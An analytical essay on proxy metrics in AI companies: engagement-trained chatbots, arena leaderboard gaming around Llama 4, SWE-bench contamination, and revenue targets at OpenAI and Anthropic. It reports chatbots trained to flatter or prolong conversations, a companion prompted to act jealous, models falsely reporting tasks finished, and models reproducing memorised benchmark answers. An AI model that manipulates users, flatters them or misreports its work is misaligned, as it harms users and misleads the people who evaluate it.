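Nie and colleagues defend their work mainly on scientific grounds and spend little time arguing that more engagement is good for people. They argue that millions of people already use companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose makers publish little about how they build them, and that researchers have neglected social chat because it is hard to evaluate. By publishing its methods and a failure, the team lets others see what works. This is a fair point, since outsiders can criticise Meta's choice of goal in detail only because the team wrote it down. Character.AI's users have no comparable document.

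They also argue that the process corrects itself, because frequent testing against many measures catches problems within a few versions. False refusals rose sharply in version 5 and then came down again, and engagement recovered after version 12. These results support the claim for problems the team was measuring, but they give no reason to expect the same for dependence or regret, which the team did not measure.

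Training for engagement is easier to defend for characters than for assistants. Someone asking ChatGPT about a tax form wants to finish and leave, while someone bantering with a fictional detective has no task to finish, and wanting to continue is a large part of enjoying a story. For pure entertainment, engagement may therefore be a fairly good proxy for the value users get. It is a worse proxy when someone treats a character as a friend, and the same model plays both kinds of character. Entertainment can also be moreish, so that people carry on past the point where they would have liked to stop.

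Mark Zuckerberg said in court that Meta had moved away from time-spent goals in 2017. The paper doesn't strictly contradict this, since depth apparently counts messages rather than time. But by 2024 one of Meta's teams was again trying to get each user to do more with a product.

### Chai's chatbots and Musk's user seconds

Chai, a smaller company whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors or fictional characters, published a similar approach three years before Meta. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes engagement and entertainment as the critical properties to optimise in a social chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether the user would keep chatting after a reply. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to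 70% longer.

In a thirty-day test, they compared this reward with one that predicted whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button for a different one:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding annoying replies brought back about twice as many extra users but barely lengthened conversations. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, conversation length and retention are evidently different kinds of engagement, and a company that wants users to return would train a different chatbot from one that wants longer conversations.

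Chai nevertheless came to favour time spent over retention. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that picks one of three small models at random to write each reply, and found that it beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both metrics. They describe average time per visiting user as a proxy and, in the same sentence, as "the main objective function". They preferred it because good conversations "are likely to keep users captivated for longer". OpenAI later made the opposite choice for ChatGPT, rejecting time spent and keeping return rates.

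Elon Musk's company xAI has reportedly used a metric of how long people spend conversing with its chatbot, Grok. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 *Washington Post* investigation, that Musk had championed this metric, called "user active seconds", in meeting after meeting. The claim comes from two unnamed people, and xAI didn't respond to the *Post*'s questions. It fits Musk's earlier habits. In January 2024 he boasted that people were spending 360.7 billion seconds, or about 100 million hours, on his social network X, as Robison (2024) reported in *Fortune*.

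Neither report mentions a level that Grok's staff had to reach by a set date. They would still have known what Musk wanted from his enthusiasm, but that enthusiasm is weaker evidence of a target than OpenAI's goal of 5% more daily users.

The *Post* also obtained the instructions for Grok's companion characters. One told Ani, an anime-style woman, to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another told a companion to add a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. Siddiqui and colleagues could quote these instructions because someone had written them down. A model trained on what keeps people talking can learn to act jealous, or to ask a question when the chat stalls, without any such instruction. An outsider who obtained its prompts would then find no sign of this behavior in them.

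## Model leaderboards and benchmarks as targets

AI labs adopted return rates and time spent as metrics from older internet companies, but they also pursue leaderboard and benchmark scores, which Facebook and YouTube never had. On leaderboards, people compare the answers of rival models. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. Researchers designed both to measure how good a model is, regardless of whether people use it habitually, but a lab can raise its scores on both without improving the model it sells.

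### How an arena turns votes into a rating

The best-known leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its main mode. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models that the site picks. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then votes that one model is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can favour a model for its reputation.

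Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that met strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that suits chatbots for the same reason it suits sports teams, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

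The site calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. Meta's team used the same formula, apart from the scale, with its reward model.

In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, which a Chinese technology site published as IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came tenth with 1501. The gap is 26 points, so

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(−26/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.861) = 0.537

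Excluding ties, voters would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time. Few users would notice such a difference, but first place is much more useful to a lab for publicity than tenth. According to The Next Web (2026), labs and developers consult the rankings before releases and product decisions. Willison (2025), a developer and blogger, wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

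### The best of 27

Arena lets labs test unreleased models under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) drew on records of 2 million votes and found that a few large companies used this option far more than anyone else. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private models on the site and Meta had 27, while academic labs had none. A company could release the variant that scored best and leave the other results unpublished.

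This inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Gemini 4 Carbon's 1527, for example, came from 4,262 votes and had a margin of ±10 points, so its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, was about 5 points. Among 27 equally good variants, some will score too high by luck and some too low, and the highest will on average be about two standard errors too high:

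| Equally good variants tested | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | In points, if one standard error is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 |

Ten points would have lifted the model in seventh place that November to a tie for third.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the gain disappears as new people vote. Half of the winner's luck is gone once it collects as many new votes as it already had. Singh and colleagues had published much larger figures from a simulation, but these are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ, and it has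 the better argument about the size of the luck.

Real variants do differ, however. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and two versions of a larger one, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the copies' margins of error overlap, but a lab that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. The gap between the two versions is harder to attribute to chance, and more votes won't remove an advantage that comes from a real difference.

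According to The Decoder, LMArena's operators wrote that if private testing helps labs suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". But users also preferred HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Arena voters, like people who click thumbs-up, judge an answer soon after reading it, so a lab that picks their favourite among 27 variants may be picking the most flattering one.

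Large labs also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 30%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from arena questions, but the change helped little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting. That caution is fair, but Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard's results correlate very closely with the arena's.

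One of the disputes was mostly about which models count as open. LMArena said open models took part in 40.9% of battles and accused the researchers of putting the figure at 8.8%. That figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the researchers' figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any lab could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues believe only some labs knew they could test many variants at once.

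### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, after testing 27 private variants. It advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, placing second. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then noticed in the small print that Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality". People who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Willison told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

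LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Meta's Maverick model. The Decoder (2025) found that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta released a different version from the one voters had liked. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That drop of thirty places is probably too large to be due to chance.

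Meta said it experimented with "all types of custom variants" and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules, though LMArena said it should have made the customisation clearer. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Meta's own small print supports his account of the arena. His claim about other benchmarks is harder to check, and he was leaving to start his own company.

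### The arena since then

Arena's revised policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a lab that wants a score listed before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Arena also marks scores from pre-release voting as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It now keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had requested after finding that the site had quietly dropped 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

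"The Leaderboard Illusion" also recommended that Arena publish every private score and cap the number of variants a lab can test at once, for example at three. Arena did neither, so labs can still test several variants privately and withdraw the losers. The new rules would probably prevent a repeat of Llama 4, and collecting fresh votes removes the benefit of a lucky private score. But a lab can still choose the variant voters like best, provided it then releases that model.

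LMArena has sold evaluations to businesses and AI labs since September 2025, according to its blog. A year later it had more than $100 million in annualised revenue and a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The labs it ranks can therefore be its customers, as broadcasters were the customers of the firms that rated them. This doesn't show that any lab has bought a better rank, and the ranking would soon be worth little if labs could.

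The general ranking may soon stop being useful for comparing the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 entered it in November 2026 with 1503 points, the same score as the much earlier Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had no model in the top ten. In the separate ranking for building web pages, Fable 5.2 came first, 81 points above the tenth model, which means voters would prefer its pages to that model's about 61% of the time. Voters apparently find it easier to tell strong models apart when they can see whether a web page works than when they read two good answers to an everyday question.

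Arena has responded by measuring more than preference. In October 2026 it introduced a ranking that covers whether models do things nobody asked for, misattribute statements or falsely report that a task is finished, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

### The coding tests that OpenAI retired

Adding emoticons to an answer doesn't raise its score on an automatically marked benchmark. Many early benchmarks of this kind were multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Singh and colleagues note that these didn't reflect the open-ended ways people had begun to use the models. Coding tests were closer to real work.

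SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write its own fix. It passes if tests that used to fail now succeed and everything that worked before still works. The model never sees the tests. Some tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 tasks and in August 2024 published the 500 it considered sound as SWE-bench Verified.

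OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the new benchmark as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The ability to do software engineering without human help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy, so a high score was a reason for caution. High scores soon became a selling point too. Labs routinely reported their SWE-bench results when they released a model, and Gizmodo described bragging with technical data as something every AI company now does at a major release. OpenAI says that such results inform its decisions about deployment and safety, though this is weaker than a rule that a model must reach a certain score.

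Labs usually run these tests on their own models, so they can choose favourable conditions. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 model and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had altered the set-up, which Reiter thought "could perhaps be justified" but made comparisons with other models meaningless.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example,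 one task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report didn't mention.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and failed all of these would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left little room to measure further improvement. To score above that 84%, a model would have to pass tests that a good programmer would probably fail, and the easiest way to do that is to have seen the answer.

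Some models had evidently seen the benchmark's answers in training. The bug reports and their repairs are public, so labs collect them along with their other training data. Researchers call this contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one task it recalled a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced repairs or parts of the task descriptions that they could only have known from training. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. A lab can contaminate a benchmark this way by accident, so inflated scores don't prove that anyone meant to cheat.

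OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that let incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting old bug reports.

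### Compared with engagement metrics

| | Engagement metric | Arena rating | Coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number | The company, by its own definition | An outside firm, from visitors' votes | Researchers or labs write the tasks, and the lab usually runs them |
| Who sees it | Mainly the company | Everyone, except for private tests | Everyone, if the lab publishes it |
| What can raise it without a more capable model | Habit, dependence, notifications | Length, tone, flattery, luck | Memorised answers, weak tests, a favourable set-up |

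The most important practical difference between leaderboard scores and engagement metrics is that outsiders can check leaderboard scores more easily. Within days of the Llama 4 release, they caught Meta promoting a score from a different version of the model than the one it had released, because the score and the small print were public and anyone could download the model. They learned about Facebook's and Instagram's goals for time spent years later, from leaks and lawsuits. Publicity also makes a score more tempting to game, since customers are more likely to look at a ranking than to choose a chatbot by how often its users return.

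Metrics differ in how much a high score depends on a model's capability. A model can pass a sound coding test it hasn't seen before only if its code works. A return rate can rise because users are lonely, even if the model hasn't improved. An arena rating falls in between, because voters notice many bad answers but may miss a confident mistake in a subject they don't know.

### The case for competing on benchmarks

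Scores on SWE-Bench Pro are evidence of real progress even though many of its tasks are faulty. OpenAI's human reviewers, whose count was the stricter of its two, judged 34.1% of the tasks faulty. Even if the best model passed all of these, its score of 80.3% means that it also passed sound tasks amounting to 46.2% of the benchmark. Eight months earlier, the best model had passed only 23.3% of all the tasks, sound and faulty together, so the number of sound tasks that the best model could solve had at least roughly doubled. Contamination could explain part of this, but OpenAI found much less of it in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

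Labs had many commercial reasons to make models better at programming, so a doubled score doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. But a shared test, like the Netflix Prize, lets labs learn which of their ideas work and when a rival has found something better. Singh and colleagues, despite their criticism, credit leaderboards with a pivotal role in technical progress.

AI labs can also keep a benchmark's tasks private, as Netflix did with the ratings that decided its prize. OpenAI already uses one such benchmark, GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. This costs more than collecting bug reports. Keeping the tasks private also makes everyone else rely on whoever holds them, which is one of the risks *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses. Outsiders can't check private tasks for faults the way OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro's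 public tasks, a third of which it found to be faulty.

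## OpenAI and Anthropic: revenue as the main metric

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company would now base its decisions on "time-discounted revenue". He asked them to consider what a project would earn before they started it. He also told them to stop pursuing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". OpenAI was preparing to go public in 2027. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report on the memo.

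Weekly users are a loose proxy for revenue, as Brockman said. In December OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million, or one in twelve, paid for a subscription, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). Weekly users had grown by about a fifth since the end of July, yet annualised revenue barely moved in October and November.

Revenue is also a proxy. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and many things that earn money do nothing for that. Brockman acknowledged that revenue and the mission could conflict. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him asking staff to welcome pressures that encourage good business habits and to resist any that "get in the way of the mission". This instruction resembles a guardrail, but the published extracts give no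 way to measure it. Staff can look up what a feature earns, but they have to argue about whether it gets in the way of the mission. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers chose to follow good figures for user preference and return rates over the judgement of a few experts.

*OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) concludes that safety isn't OpenAI's key priority in the months before the share sale. The quoted passages don't quite support that, since Brockman called revenue the most important "business metric", which leaves room for aims that aren't business metrics. But they fit poorly with what Sam Altman said in September. Explaining why OpenAI had put off the sale, he said it might have to take decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business".

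A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told Bloomberg that the company still intends to increase its number of weekly users. Brockman also made exceptions for long-term work such as drug development, and for keeping OpenAI's reasoning models among the best. He expects those models to be the main foundation of its revenue over two years.

### Why discounting favours short projects

A company would usually rather have a dollar today than a dollar in two years. It can use today's dollar in the meantime, and the later one may never arrive. The present value of future revenue is the amount today that the company considers equally good. If a project will bring in revenue *R* after *t* years, and the company's annual discount rate is *r*, then

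Present value = *R*/(1 + *r*)^*t*

Suppose one team at an AI lab can add a feature that brings in $100 million after six months, and another can build a product that brings in $150 million after two years. The table treats each as a single payment:

| Annual discount rate | $100 million in six months | $150 million in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $150 million |
| 10% | $95 million | $124 million |
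| 31% | $87 million | $87 million |
| 50% | $82 million | $67 million |
| 100% | $71 million | $38 million |

At 10% the two-year product is clearly better. Above 31% the six-month feature wins, even though it brings in a third less money.

Brockman wrote in his memo that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should look about six months ahead, which suggests a high discount rate, though the published extracts don't give one. There are decent reasons for a high rate. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will make a product worthless before it earns anything in two years, the product's expected revenue halves, which has the same effect as an annual discount rate of 41%. OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, so it needs money soon.

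Discounting shrinks later losses as well as later gains. Suppose a lab makes its chatbot more flattering, earns an extra $100 million after six months, then loses $150 million after two years because customers have stopped trusting the chatbot's advice. At a discount rate of 10%, the change costs the lab $29 million in present value, so it should leave the chatbot alone. At 50%, the same change is worth $15 million, so the lab could still go ahead even if it forecast the loss of trust perfectly.

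Time-discounted revenue also leaves out costs, whereas investors normally discount the cash that remains after costs. A project that spends $120 million to bring in $100 million would still raise the metric. Brockman partly dealt with this by asking for efficient use of computing power, so that OpenAI can use what it saves to earn more.

The other weakness is that future revenue is a forecast, and the team making the forecast may want its own project approved. It can raise its time-discounted revenue by being optimistic. Yildirim notes that time-discounted revenue isn't a generally accepted metric, so investors have no standard definition to hold OpenAI to.

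### From a billion users to a revenue target

OpenAI was about seven months late to its goal of a billion weekly users, but *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) still ranks ChatGPT among the fastest-growing online services.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly when a billion people were using ChatGPT, because the company may count someone with several accounts or devices more than once. If one person in five were counted twice, to use an invented figure, ChatGPT would have reached a billion people only when OpenAI's count reached 1.2 billion. Even a modest amount of double counting could move the milestone by months.

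Revenue is harder to count twice because somebody has to pay it. OpenAI also missed its revenue targets. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on the day of the memo that annualised revenue had ended November at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, which implies a target of a little over $62 billion. Yildirim, citing the *Journal*, attributes much of the shortfall to the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

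In May the *Journal* had already reported that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, was worried about missing revenue targets given OpenAI's large spending commitments, and had privately suggested delaying the share sale until 2027. In public she said that OpenAI was meeting its objectives and faced a "vertical wall of demand" (Fortune, 2026). By August she was telling staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

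OpenAI responded to the December report by saying that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was growing fast. It gave no figures for advertising, which Altman had postponed a year earlier.

Advertising is the most direct way for OpenAI to earn money from the 1.1 billion weekly ChatGPT users who don't subscribe. A target for weekly users gives OpenAI no direct reason to prolong conversations, but advertising does, because it can show more adverts in a longer conversation. By replacing weekly users with revenue as its main metric, OpenAI may therefore return to pursuing time spent, which it rejected as a measure of success in August 2025.

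Subscriptions give OpenAI less reason than adverts do to prolong conversations. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however much they chat, and every extra message uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. As at Netflix, subscription revenue depends on whether subscribers keep paying. The new goal therefore pushes OpenAI towards longer conversations more strongly when more of its revenue comes from adverts.

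### Run rates and partner sales

OpenAI's $50 billion revenue figure is a run rate, not the amount it took in during the year to November. A run rate is an estimate of what a company would take in over a year if it carried on as it is now. Companies typically multiply the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026), so $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in one month.

Run rate and actual revenue can differ widely when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic announced a run rate of $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. But its revenue for January to June was $16.3 billion, according to the share-sale filing described in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Both figures can be accurate, but the run rate overstates revenue for the past six months and may underestimate revenue for the next twelve.

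Multiplying by 12 also magnifies anything unusual about the month. If one customer accidentally spends an extra $500 million in May and never does so again, the run rate based on May rises by $6 billion. And companies don't all use the same method. A run rate isn't part of American accounting standards, and some companies annualise recent orders instead of revenue, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

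Some people dismissed Anthropic's run rates because they came from Anthropic. Willison replied that the company had published them when it raised money, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. This is a good reason to believe Anthropic reported the figures honestly, but one month's revenue may still be a poor guide to a year's.

Companies also choose how to count sales through partners. Suppose a business buys $100 of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Amazon's online marketplace for software, and Amazon keeps $20. If Anthropic counts gross, it reports revenue of $100 and a cost of $20. If it counts net, it reports revenue of $80. It has $80 left either way. (Accounting rules make the choice depend on whether the seller controls the service before the customer receives it, which can come down to the details of a contract.)

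Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out that Anthropic counts revenue gross, which raises its headline figure compared with rivals that count net. The effect could be large, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If all three kept the hypothetical 20%, net counting would reduce $16.3 billion to about $14.7 billion. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, but measuring the gap requires counting both companies' revenue the same way.

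Profit depends even more on how it is defined, so a target to raise it would have to specify which measure to use. For the same six months, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes the company had issued that convert into shares. The adjusted profit excludes the cost of shares given to staff and some charitable donations.

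### Anthropic's customers and commitments

Anthropic depends much more on businesses than on the general public. An analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* thought Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". MediaPost adds that Anthropic isn't building an advertising network. Without adverts to show, Anthropic has less to gain than OpenAI from keeping people talking to its chatbot.

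Anthropic's IPO filing sorts customers by how much they spend. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 pay at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of them would hurt Anthropic far more than losing a million free users would hurt OpenAI.

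Many of these customers pay for what they use and haven't promised to stay. But Anthropic has promised to buy computing power for years, with minimum payments even if it doesn't need the capacity. One investor quoted by Fried put these commitments at $637 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), puts them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate, so even the lower estimate equals more than nine years of revenue at that level. Some of the contracts are easier to leave, such as the large deal with SpaceX, which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice. Still, Anthropic has to keep revenue growing to pay for what it has ordered, even if no one tells the staff to make that their goal.

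Shareholders have limited power to add to this pressure, because the seven founders control the company through a special class of shares. Employees have a different kind of influence. Anthropic warns investors in the filing that many employees joined because of its safety mission and may lose motivation or leave if they come to think the company isn't living up to it. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. A document meant to sell shares is a poor guide to what a company would give up, since few investors want to read about money it intends to forgo.

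One advantage of business revenue as a measure is that it responds quickly to quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong model from OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue then stalled after the disappointing GPT-6.2. In both cases, customers seem to have noticed that a model was worse than they had hoped and adjusted their spending. ChatGPT's return rate, by contrast, went up when the model became more sycophantic.

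But revenue reflects only what the person paying notices and cares about. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, out of about $33 billion. Some outside experts believe much of it came from distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Until Anthropic identified these customers, their spending would have looked like healthy growth.

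### What billing by the token rewards

AI labs charge many businesses by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The bill covers the text a model reads and writes, including its intermediate reasoning. Willison (2026) reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that business customers of both companies were paying these usage-based prices by May 2026, and that some were surprised at how much their staff had spent.

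Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens, and a customer asks its model to fix a bug. An efficient model uses 200,000 tokens, which costs $2. A wasteful one rereads the same files, uses a million tokens and costs $10. The customer gets the same fix, but the lab takes in five times as much from the wasteful model, so that model looks better when measured by tokens sold or revenue.

The incentive to waste tokens weakens when a lab is short of computing power. At $10 per million tokens, a lab that can produce only a million tokens takes in $10 whether it sells five efficient repairs or one wasteful one. With the efficient model, it satisfies five customers instead of one and could probably charge more per token. This fits Brockman's remark that using computing power more efficiently would help OpenAI earn more. The incentive to waste tokens is stronger for a lab with idle machines and large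 minimum payments.

Business customers also get a bill for the tokens they use, whereas someone who watches YouTube for an hour longer than they meant to gets no bill for the lost time. Some organisations have already cut back because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Forrester expected Anthropic to respond by making its programming tool cheaper to run, even if that meant improving its capabilities less. Businesses can also threaten to leave. The head of one company told Axios that the risk of customers switching to cheaper models was "existential" for the labs.

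The best-known story about these bills rests on a second-hand remark, which is thin evidence. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an unnamed consultant as saying that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month after failing to set limits on its employees' use. Even at the run rate Anthropic announced in May, that is about 13% of a month's revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers averaged about 5% each over the first nine months of the year, so the client's share that month may have been more than twice their average.

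A bill discourages waste only if the customer wants to keep the bill small. An employer might instead treat token use as a sign that staff are using AI well and rank them by it, as Gawker ranked its writers by the visitors they attracted. The programmer who used a million tokens on the bug would then rank above the one who used 200,000. Anyone near the bottom could catch up by having a model recheck the same code overnight. The lab's revenue would also rise, and neither company would discover the waste until someone compared the bill with the work done.

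## Why proxy objectives persist: the cases compared

In most of these cases, somebody inside the company knew the number was a poor stand-in for the goal. Facebook's data scientists wrote memos about the side effects of rewarding comments, and OpenAI's Model Behavior team objected to HH before its release. The companies usually kept using the number anyway, at least for a while. Research on law schools, managers' judgement and pay suggests several reasons.

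### Law schools and the ranking they couldn't ignore

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. They relied mainly on interviews with deans, other administrators and professors. The magazine combined each school's reputation, its students' test scores and grades, its graduates' employment and its resources into a single score.

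*Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes schools' reactions to their rank, which ranged from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal. Most educators criticised the magazine's methods and resented its influence, but they couldn't ignore the ranking because a change in rank affected how many people applied and what alumni and employers thought of the school.

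Two mechanisms gave the ranking this power. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a judgement and so make it come true. Suppose two law schools, North and South, are equally good, but luck puts North one point ahead this year. Some strong applicants choose North for that reason, and their test scores earn it an extra half a point in next year's ranking. Even if luck then favours neither school, North will lead by half a point, and it will really have the stronger students. Anyone who then checks the ranking against the students' test scores will conclude that it was right all along.

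The same can happen with broadcast ratings. If a ratings firm undercounts a group of listeners and stations drop the programmes made for that group, its members may start listening less, which would make the low figure accurate.

The other mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different things on a single scale. A law school that trains public defenders for its own city does a different job from one that sends graduates to Wall Street firms. Once both have a score, one ranks forty places below the other, and the lower-ranked school's dean has to explain why.

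Espeland and Sauder found that schools responded in three ways. They moved resources, for example by giving scholarships to applicants with high test scores instead of those who needed the money. They redefined jobs, so that careers staff had less time to advise students, which didn't count in the ranking, because they had to trace what graduates were doing, which did. And some gamed the figures, for example by steering applicants with low scores into part-time programmes that the magazine didn't count.

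Gaming attracts the most criticism, but it may be the easiest of these to undo. A school can abandon a trick in one admissions season, but it takes longer to cut a scholarship budget that students now expect or a job that somebody holds.

Interviews are good evidence of how people understood the ranking and what they did about it. They can't show how many schools gamed the figures, or how much scholarship money they would have moved anyway to compete for students.

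Withdrawing didn't free the schools from the rankings either. In November 2022 the law schools of Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop giving *U.S. News* data, and others followed. The magazine kept ranking them using public information, so applicants could still compare them with their rivals.

The law school case is only partly comparable to engagement metrics because an outsider ranked the schools, as ratings firms rank broadcasters and Arena ranks AI models. Facebook set its own metric, and it replaced time spent with comments and reactions when Mark Zuckerberg decided to. A company moves closer to the schools' position when it starts publishing a number that investors then expect to see every quarter.

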